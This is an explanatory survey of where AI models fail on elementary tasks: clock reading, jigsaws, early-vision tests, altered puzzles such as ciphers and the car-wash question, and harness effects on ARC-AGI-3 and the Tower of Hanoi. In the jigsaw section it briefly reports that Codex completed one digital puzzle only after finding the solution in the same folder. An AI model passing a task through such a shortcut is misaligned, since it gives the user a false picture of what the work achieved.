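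Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. According to Rojas, these errors include misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting separate objects (23%).

Visual mistakes outnumber the others partly because 58% of the questions include a picture, but that doesn't explain the whole imbalance. Even if every non-visual mistake came from questions without a picture, the error rate would still be about twice as high on questions with one.

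Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helps far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, probably because models do most of their reasoning in words. A model can check a sum by writing it out again. But if its encoding of a picture puts the steam above the wrong mug, a longer chain of reasoning starts from the same mistake, whereas a person in doubt would look at the picture again.

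### Reading a clock

ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, tests one visual skill in detail: reading analog clocks. It has 720 questions about 180 clocks in 36 designs, with Roman or Arabic numerals and different orientations. The simplest questions ask for the time, or whether the hands show an impossible one. The others, described in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, ask the model to add or subtract some time, turn one hand by a given angle, or convert New York time to that of another city.

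The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that five people got 89.1% right on a clock-reading test, while the best of eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13.3%. The human score suggests that these clocks are harder to read than ordinary kitchen clocks, and some also show the date or the day of the week. The choice of dials makes a large difference. In an earlier Chinese study that The Decoder mentions, GPT-4o scored 54.8% on questions about dashboards, which included reading clocks and gauges.

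Scores have risen quickly since then. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba leads a later ClockBench leaderboard with 39.4%. In April 2026, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported 50.6% for GPT-5.4 High and 90.1% for people (Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*). By September the best model had reached 66.7% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). The figures are not perfectly comparable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% in the first report and 18.9% on the later leaderboard. But such differences are far too small to explain a rise from 13% to 67% in a year.

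Surprisingly, the versions built to reason more did much worse on these clocks. Alibaba's 39.4% came from the version of Qwen 3-VL that answers directly, while the "Thinking" version of the same size, which reasons first, scored only 14.4%. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 High scored 11.1%. The disadvantage didn't last, as GPT-5.4 High, which led in April, also reasons at length.

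One cause of the errors may be that the hour hand is short. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels on the dial, but their accuracy collapses when the tip stops short of them. The minute hand usually reaches the numerals and the hour hand doesn't, so the model has to extend the hour hand's line in its representation of the image. If this is right, the same weakness should show up with speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges. It would also mean that a model can know how clocks work and do the arithmetic correctly, but still give the wrong time because it misjudges where the hour hand points.

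### Jigsaw puzzles

August photographed the pieces of a half-finished jigsaw in July 2026 and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find five pieces that fitted together. Codex wrote a sensible plan based on published methods, then proposed five matches. None were close, and some were physically impossible. Cleaner photographs gave it better outlines of the pieces but no better matches.

August moved the project to Anthropic's Claude Fable, which suggested a good method: store each edge of a piece as a curve, reverse and flip the curves of the other pieces, and measure the gap between the two. A true match would leave almost no gap. The results improved, but most of the suggested matches were still wrong. With a 100-piece Snoopy puzzle, Claude separated the pieces from the background perfectly but had trouble finding their corners. It never completed even the border, although August corrected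 many of its mistakes by hand.

Codex did somewhat better with digital puzzles. It assembled a 36-piece puzzle on its first attempt when all the pieces were already the right way up. It completed a second puzzle only after finding the solution in the same folder as the pieces. It struggled with a third, which showed a brightly coloured bullseye. When August then asked what the finished picture would look like, Codex listed the coloured rings in the right order and drew the bullseye accurately. Using that drawing as a guide, it assembled the centre correctly but made more and more errors towards the edges.

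Codex could work out the finished picture from the pieces, but it did not use that picture until August told it to, whereas most people would start with it.

These were one person's informal trials, and August calls them "a lark". A 100-piece jigsaw also stretches the definition of an elementary task, because it takes a while and people solve it with the pieces in their hands. Matching loose pieces from a photograph would slow most people down. But the models also got wrong that two knobs won't fit together, which anyone can see.

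August cites a more systematic study from 2025, which used 1,100 photographs. The best models put the pieces in the right order about 30% of the time, and people did so more than 90% of the time. In another paper that August quotes, models that started close to random guessing on the simplest jigsaws became almost perfect after reinforcement learning on such puzzles, and could then solve more complex arrangements they had not seen. This supports August's guess that models are bad at jigsaws largely because nobody has trained them on jigsaws. The same training might not be enough for photographs of a real puzzle, where the model first has to find the pieces and trace their edges.

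### Tests based on young children's vision

Clocks and jigsaws both depend on things people learn. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead built *BabyVision* to test visual skills that children have before they can read or, in some cases, speak. They took examples from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, searched for similar images, and threw out any that relied on reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on each answer. The final set has 388 questions of 22 types, such as finding the odd one out, matching an object to its shadow, and following a line through a tangle.

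Adults scored 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in January 2026, scored 49.7%, and the runner-up was about 15 points behind. All models with adjustable reasoning ran at the highest setting. In a small trial with children, six-year-olds did about 20% better than Gemini.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
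| Finding the shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| Finding the two that match | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Following connected lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

Gemini scored much higher than GPT-5.2 on the first three types in the table and much lower on the last, so different models can have different weaknesses even within a narrow area like early vision. Adults scored 80% on finding a matching pair, which shows that some tasks from children's books are not trivial for adults.

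Following a line is the clearest example of a task that suits people but not models. A person can trace the line with a finger, but a model that answers in words has to keep track of it through every crossing. Chen and colleagues found that models often continued along the wrong line, so they made a second version of the test in which image and video generators draw the answer on the picture. The generators showed promising gains in following lines and spotting small differences, though they were still unreliable. Some of the models' failure may come from having to turn a visual task into words.

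The BabyVision scores are from late-2025 models. The best ClockBench score rose from 39.4% for that generation to 66.7% by September 2026, so newer models probably do better on BabyVision too.

### Which failures have gone

The first elementary failures to disappear were mostly in text. Leading models now handle the well-known letter-counting questions and the comparison of 9.11 with 9.9 that Karpathy listed in 2024. Visual failures have lasted longer, though to varying degrees.

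| Task | People | Best model, with date | Has the failure gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | 41.7% (2024), about 76% (November 2025) | Nearly, by late 2025 |
| Humanity's First Exam, one attempt | 90.8% on the seed questions | 97.8% (November 2026) | On average, though not on every question |
| ClockBench | 89–91% | 13.3% (September 2025), 66.7% (September 2026) | About two-thirds of the gap has closed |
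| Jigsaw pieces | over 90% | about 30% (2025) | Not for photographs of real puzzles in July 2026 |
| BabyVision | 94.1% | 49.7% (January 2026) | Not in January 2026 |

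## Changed versions of familiar problems

A model that correctly answers a well-known puzzle may have worked it out, or it may be repeating an answer from its training text. Researchers try to tell the two apart by changing the puzzle so that the familiar answer is wrong but the reasoning is just as easy. They attribute any fall in accuracy to the loss of familiarity. The variants in Humanity's First Exam are a milder form of this test.

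### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues explain the logic most clearly in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), where they treat a task as a rule that turns an input into an output under some background condition. For the sum 15 + 27, the usual condition is that we count in tens, which gives 42. In base 9, each column is worth nine times the one to its right. The units add up to 12, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 43. The procedure is the same except for the base. A model that has learned how to carry should therefore do about equally well in both bases, while one that has memorised sums in base 10 should do much worse in base 9.

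A model might also fail because it ignored the new condition and kept working in base 10. Wu, Qiu and colleagues therefore added an easy check to each task, such as asking which number comes after 18 in base 9 (it is 20). A model that passes the check but still gets the sums wrong has processed the instruction but can't apply it reliably.

A model may also do worse after a change because the new question is longer, contains bigger numbers or has a second reasonable reading. The best way to rule out these explanations is to give people the same variants. If their accuracy falls as much as the model's, the change simply made the question harder. The best-known studies of 2023 and 2024 mostly did not include this comparison.

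Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks. Besides arithmetic, these included chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, chords on a retuned guitar, and a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. The models beat chance on most of the changed tasks but did consistently worse on them than on the originals. The team concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

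*A2RBench* (2026), a later test of abstract puzzles, includes versions that replace familiar symbols with others. Its puzzles are hard even without this change. On a subset of 108, GPT-5 scored 38% and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 23%. GPT-5.4 used less than a third as many tokens, so its lower score may reflect less test-time reasoning rather than less ability.

### A farmer, a goat and no cabbage

A familiar puzzle can also become trivial. In the classic version, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer leaves them together, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings:

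1. Take the goat over.
2. Return alone.
3. Take the wolf over.
4. Bring the goat back.
5. Take the cabbage over.
6. Return alone.
7. Take the goat over again.

One changed version of the river-crossing puzzle leaves out the wolf and the cabbage. A farmer and a goat want to cross a river in a boat that holds both, so one crossing is enough. In 2024 people posted replies from leading models in which the farmer correctly took the goat across but then went back for more trips. In some replies, the farmer fetched a cabbage that the question had never mentioned.

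Pretraining makes this mistake easy to understand. Many texts mention a farmer, a goat, a river and a boat together, and nearly all of them go on to give the standard solution with seven crossings. After "the farmer takes the goat across", the most probable next step is therefore that the farmer returns alone. Once the model has written that, it will most probably add that the farmer returned to fetch the cabbage.

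The changed puzzle is easier than the original, so added difficulty can't explain such a failure. A more reasonable defence is that the question looks like a mistake and the model answered the one it was probably meant to receive. Stating in the puzzle that the farmer has nothing else to carry would rule out this explanation.

### Ciphers that hardly anyone uses

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted which easy tasks language models would fail, based on how the models learn. A network trained to predict text should do better on tasks that are common in its training text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

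Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "stay here" becomes "uvca jgtg", and decoding means counting back two places. Every shift from 1 to 25 works the same way, but three are much more common in writing. People use 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums conventionally use 13.

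GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with any of the uncommon shifts. Some of its wrong answers were fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It put words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common in text. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so reversing an order was not in itself the difficulty.

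The second prediction also held. GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

A year later the same team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The new model scored 100% on first-letter words and 99.9% on second-letter ones. But accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. A gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared on harder items, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". Even when it got a rare cipher right, the model used far more tokens than it did on a common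 one.

Writing out the steps probably accounts for much of this improvement. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, which lacks o1's special training. The model correctly decoded a four-word message with a shift of 6 when it listed every letter substitution, but made mistakes when it encoded a message without listing them. Similarly, *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that instructions built around an explicit strategy helped most on the uncommon shifts. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so reasoning training had not made every model reliable on these ciphers.

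### Five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on changed versions of school arithmetic questions. They turned 100 questions from GSM-8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the originals. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant detail.

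In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since their size doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
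|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The effect of new names and numbers is weaker evidence than it first appeared. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points, so chance could easily move it by seven points in either direction. Phi-3-mini's score fell by 4.3 points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers on average, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of those eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant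 under a different statistical test.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant details, however, and the fall from 95% to 63% is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of these questions may be unfair, though. School problems rarely mention a number that doesn't matter, so a pupil might reasonably suppose that the small kiwis should be left out of the total. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Three-quarters calculated an answer from the numbers of animals.

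This defence is weaker for other items. In one question, the task was to find the total cost of some school supplies at current prices, which was $291. The question also included the irrelevant detail that prices had been 10% lower the year before. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a new question of this type spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up by the company Opper AI, only five of 53 models consistently got it right.

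The question works like an altered version of a famous puzzle, though it isn't one. Many texts advise people to walk short distances, but hardly any explain that you need to bring your car to a car wash, because people already know this.

Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models preferred one answer to the other. In six of them, "walk" was on average between nine and about a million times as probable as "drive". The team then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, which should make no difference because the right answer is always to drive. But the preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and each of the six switched to "drive" only at a distance somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car made "drive" more likely but did not determine the answer. The seventh model answered correctly, but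 mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

A model can therefore get the question right without taking the car into account. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right choice. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. The two versions differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word, and at least four of five human raters had to agree on every answer. The main score, which they call selectivity, is

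S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often a model chooses the more cautious option, such as driving, when the hidden condition applies, and p(R) is how often it does so when the edit has removed the condition. A model that always says "drive" has 1 − 1 = 0.

| | Condition applies, p(A) | Condition removed, p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
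| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

In results from July 2026, the best model matched people, although the human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which questions to keep. An ordinary benchmark would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, since its perfect score doesn't reflect how often it chose driving when walking was possible. Questions like the original one remained the hardest. When something had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time.

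*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder set of 1,145 questions. Each contains an impossibility, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water or paying with a photograph of banknotes, along with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and refused to go along with it 54.8% of the time. As with Humanity's First Exam, the researchers kept questions that a model had failed, so the score doesn't indicate how well models do in everyday use. A model also fails if it identifies the impossibility but supplies a plan anyway, which GPT-5.5 did on 22% of the questions. When asked about the relevant fact by itself, models that had done this often answered correctly.

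Experiments with prompts also suggest that models have the relevant knowledge, but that whether they use it depends on the text around the question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times without any instructions, and it never recommended driving. When instructions made it describe the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With those instructions alone, the model was right 100 times out of 100. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in products, it was right between 0% and 30% of the time.

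### A puzzle solver that can't stop

Commercial models learn from so much text that nobody can say exactly what they have already seen. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on only the 15-puzzle. The player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order.

He wrote each puzzle as a sentence. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, each later token names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards. A GPT, the same type of network that ChatGPT uses, then learned to predict the next token in those solutions. Before training, most of its moves were impossible. Afterwards, it solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made the same moves as the conventional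 program.

The model could not have memorised these solutions. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements, and the training set contained about one in ten million of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed the same way on a board that was already in order, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

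The training data explain both the skill and the gap. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would most likely include none. The model had learned a method that works on well-scrambled boards, and nothing in its training had rewarded it for handling easy ones. A person learns the easy boards first and would find the nearly finished board the easiest.

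In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) found something similar inside small networks trained on an artificial game. Each board had five totals, but only the first affected what the networks had to predict. Tsiokos could read the first total from a trained network's internal state 97% to 98% of the time, but the others only 5% to 10%. The networks' average error was close to zero, but on sequences built to test them, their predicted probabilities could be off by about 25 percentage points. Giving the networks exact totals removed many of the errors, but not all.

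These networks are tiny, and a commercial model has seen both easy and hard versions of most things. Still, Bhatia's experiment shows that imitation alone can produce a real, general skill together with an absurd gap, even when nothing has gone wrong in training. It also suggests that larger models may have gaps in things too obvious for people to write down.

### Do models only match patterns?

Many people have concluded from results like these that language models don't reason. They argue that a general method works whether or not a problem is familiar. For example, someone who can decode a cipher that shifts letters by 3 can also decode one that shifts them by 2. On this view, if a model's accuracy falls when only familiarity has changed, the model must have been matching the question to similar ones in its training data rather than using a general method.

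Mirzadeh and colleagues reached roughly this conclusion, suggesting that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". In 2025, several of them made a similar argument using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell makes the more limited claim that failures on reworded problems are evidence that any internal models of the world these systems have are unlike ours. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

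The argument is weakest where it moves from "partly" to "only". A model that could only recite should score close to chance on the changed task, as GPT-4 did with uncommon ciphers. A model that used only a general method should do equally well on both versions, as o1-preview did when forming words from first or second letters. Most results fall in between, so most models were probably doing some of each.

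The gaps have also shrunk as models have improved. Accuracy on second-letter words rose from 3% to 99.9% in a little over a year. If these failures showed a basic inability to reason, training the same kind of network differently should not have removed them so quickly. The car-wash question shows that new gaps keep turning up, but people now have to search harder for them. Li and colleagues found that one model matched human raters on the pairs in their study.

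People answer from habit too. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure water using three jars. The first few problems could all be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3. Most people who had practised used the long method, while people who had not practised saw the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method fails, and many of the practised group could not find the answer, though they could presumably subtract 3 from 28.

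Habit may mislead both people and models, but on different problems. Luchins had to create the habit first, and the answers to his problems were less obvious than the answer to the car wash question. Human raters scored 96% on the hidden-condition questions, so ordinary adults rarely make that mistake.

Research mathematics is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim that models only match patterns, since a model can't recite a proof that nobody has written. A defender of the claim can reply that a new proof also combines familiar steps, and that models match patterns at a more abstract level, a possibility Mirzadeh and colleagues allowed for in 2024. But mathematicians combine familiar steps too, and if "pattern" covers whatever it takes to prove a new theorem, calling a model a pattern matcher no longer helps us predict what it can't do. The more modest claim that models are less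 reliable when a task or its answer is unusual does yield predictions, and McCoy and colleagues had confirmed several of them before anyone asked a model the car wash question.

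## When a failed test shows a missing ability

Claude Sonnet 4.5 always failed the car-wash question until its instructions made it describe the situation first. It then usually answered correctly. The model could therefore work out that a car wash needs a car, although the failures alone would have suggested that it couldn't.

Cognitive scientists call what a system is able to do its competence, and what it does under particular test conditions its performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 to explain why people who know the grammar of their language still have trouble following long sentences. A language model's failure on an easy task shows that it lacks the ability only if nothing else explains the failure. People often overlook the distinction and infer that the ability is missing from the failure alone.

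| Other possible cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | The encoding of a picture loses the faint steam above a mug | Describe the picture in words |
| Memory limits | The harness deletes the model's earlier reasoning | Let the model keep it |
| Output length | The full answer is longer than the model may write | Ask for a program that produces the answer |
| Unclear instructions | The model takes a changed puzzle for a misprint | Say that the change is deliberate, and test people on the same wording |
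| Chance | One wrong answer among many right ones | Repeat the question |

Testers rarely run all of these checks. In 2026 one well-known benchmark showed how much can depend on a single one.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which also runs the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, introduces 135 small video games without instructions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and presses one of a few keys or clicks a cell. The player has to discover by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

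Ten paid members of the public tried each candidate game, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game had at least two solvers, not that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

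The score for a completed level is roughly

(h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the player took and h the number taken by a fairly efficient human tester. A player who needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the games on 25 March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 private games used to test commercial models. A player could earn about the same score by completing the first level of four games at human speed and no other levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%.

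The foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no special harness, because its human testers had no preparation either. It already knew that a harness could greatly affect scores. A team at Duke University had built one that let a model search its own history with code. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that models could perceive the games well enough, and that such harnesses mostly reflect their designers' skill.

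In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributed the low scores to faulty reasoning, based on 160 replays. The models noticed what a key did but did not use this to work out how the game worked. They mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and after completing a level they often failed to apply what it should have taught them.

### Two settings

By July the best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 7.8%. This puzzled its developers, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) traces much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model could see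 recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

OpenAI changed two settings. Sol's reasoning was kept from one move to the next, and older material was summarised instead of deleted, which is called compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the 38.3% is not comparable with the official 7.8%.

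François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but not to general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers publish the settings and the cost.

OpenAI's finding also weakens part of the diagnosis from May, because a model that forgets its reasoning after every move will have trouble carrying a lesson from one level to the next. But forgetting doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout. It also doesn't easily explain a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never put the two facts together.

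In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, Astra, with both kinds of memory. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other setup, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

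*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results that the foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
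| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### The harness or the model?

One reading of these figures is that the low scores reflect the limits of the harness rather than of the models' reasoning. The adapter gives a model a memory, which every human tester had, but no information about the games. Someone with severe amnesia would do badly at a game that takes hundreds of moves to understand, even if they could reason perfectly well about whatever was in front of them.

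On the other reading, the adapter must be supplying part of the ability, because a person doesn't need one. Deciding what is worth remembering is a skill, and some models are better at it than others. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, presumably because it kept better notes.

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with its memory intact. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, then raised the score to 95.35% with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. That score may be inflated, because they reran the weaker games and kept the better result, and because anyone can study the public games beforehand. The gain from 13% to 38% came from keeping the memory intact, while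 most of the gain from 38% to 95% came from a method that people had designed. The objection that the harness supplies part of the ability is therefore weak against the adapter but strong against a harness like this one.

Even that help soon became unnecessary. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning, without a harness telling it to. Its score also shows that the harness was only part of the problem, because the best OpenAI score with the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. Even with a working memory, Sol had scored below the average human tester. The harness and the models' missing abilities both lowered the March scores, and nobody could have worked out from the scores alone how much each contributed.

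Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, reports that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If there was hardly any private reasoning to preserve, the adapter's advantage probably came mostly from a better record of the game itself.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A year earlier, researchers had argued over the same inference but settled it less clearly. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on increasingly hard versions of four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255.

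Marcus points out in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle a little less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc one. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Occasional slips can't explain so sharp a drop. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if each move carried the same small risk of error, an 80% success rate should have fallen to about 0.8², or 64%. The Apple team also found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them, although they were well short of their output limit. Giving the models the algorithm to follow did not help.

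Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Models had to list every move, and some stopped because the list was getting too long. The test counted this as a failure to reason. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could solve the puzzle with 15 discs. In another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the test still marked models wrong for not finding one.

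Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its point about the river puzzle was correct but didn't explain every failure, because Claude had also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. The length objection works only for tall towers. At about ten tokens per move, the 8,191 moves needed for 13 discs would exceed Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens, but the 255 moves needed for 8 discs would use only about 2,500. A model might still have stopped early when it had room to finish. Writing a program for a famous puzzle shows that a model can reproduce the method, but doesn't show that it can carry out the steps itself.

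A Spanish team led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable ones, so the earlier failure was an artefact of the test. The Tower of Hanoi failure was at least partly real, because models still struggled at around eight discs even when they could solve the puzzle in stages, which made length matter less.

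Marcus accepts that many people would also fail with eight discs, but thinks this is beside the point. He argues that people fail because their memory is limited, whereas a computer has gigabytes of it, and that a machine should be as reliable as a calculator before we call it generally intelligent. It is reasonable to demand that reliability of a product, but whether a model can reason is a different question. Gigabytes of storage also don't help a model that has no access to it through its harness.

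In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their harness prompted the model for one move at a time, supplied the strategy and took repeated votes on each move. Much of the success came from the harness, since the model only had to apply a stated rule to the current position.

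### What a fair comparison requires

Psychologists who compare species try to avoid tests that suit one animal's body or senses better than another's. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argues for the same care when comparing people with machines. Researchers can place human limits on the machine, place the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

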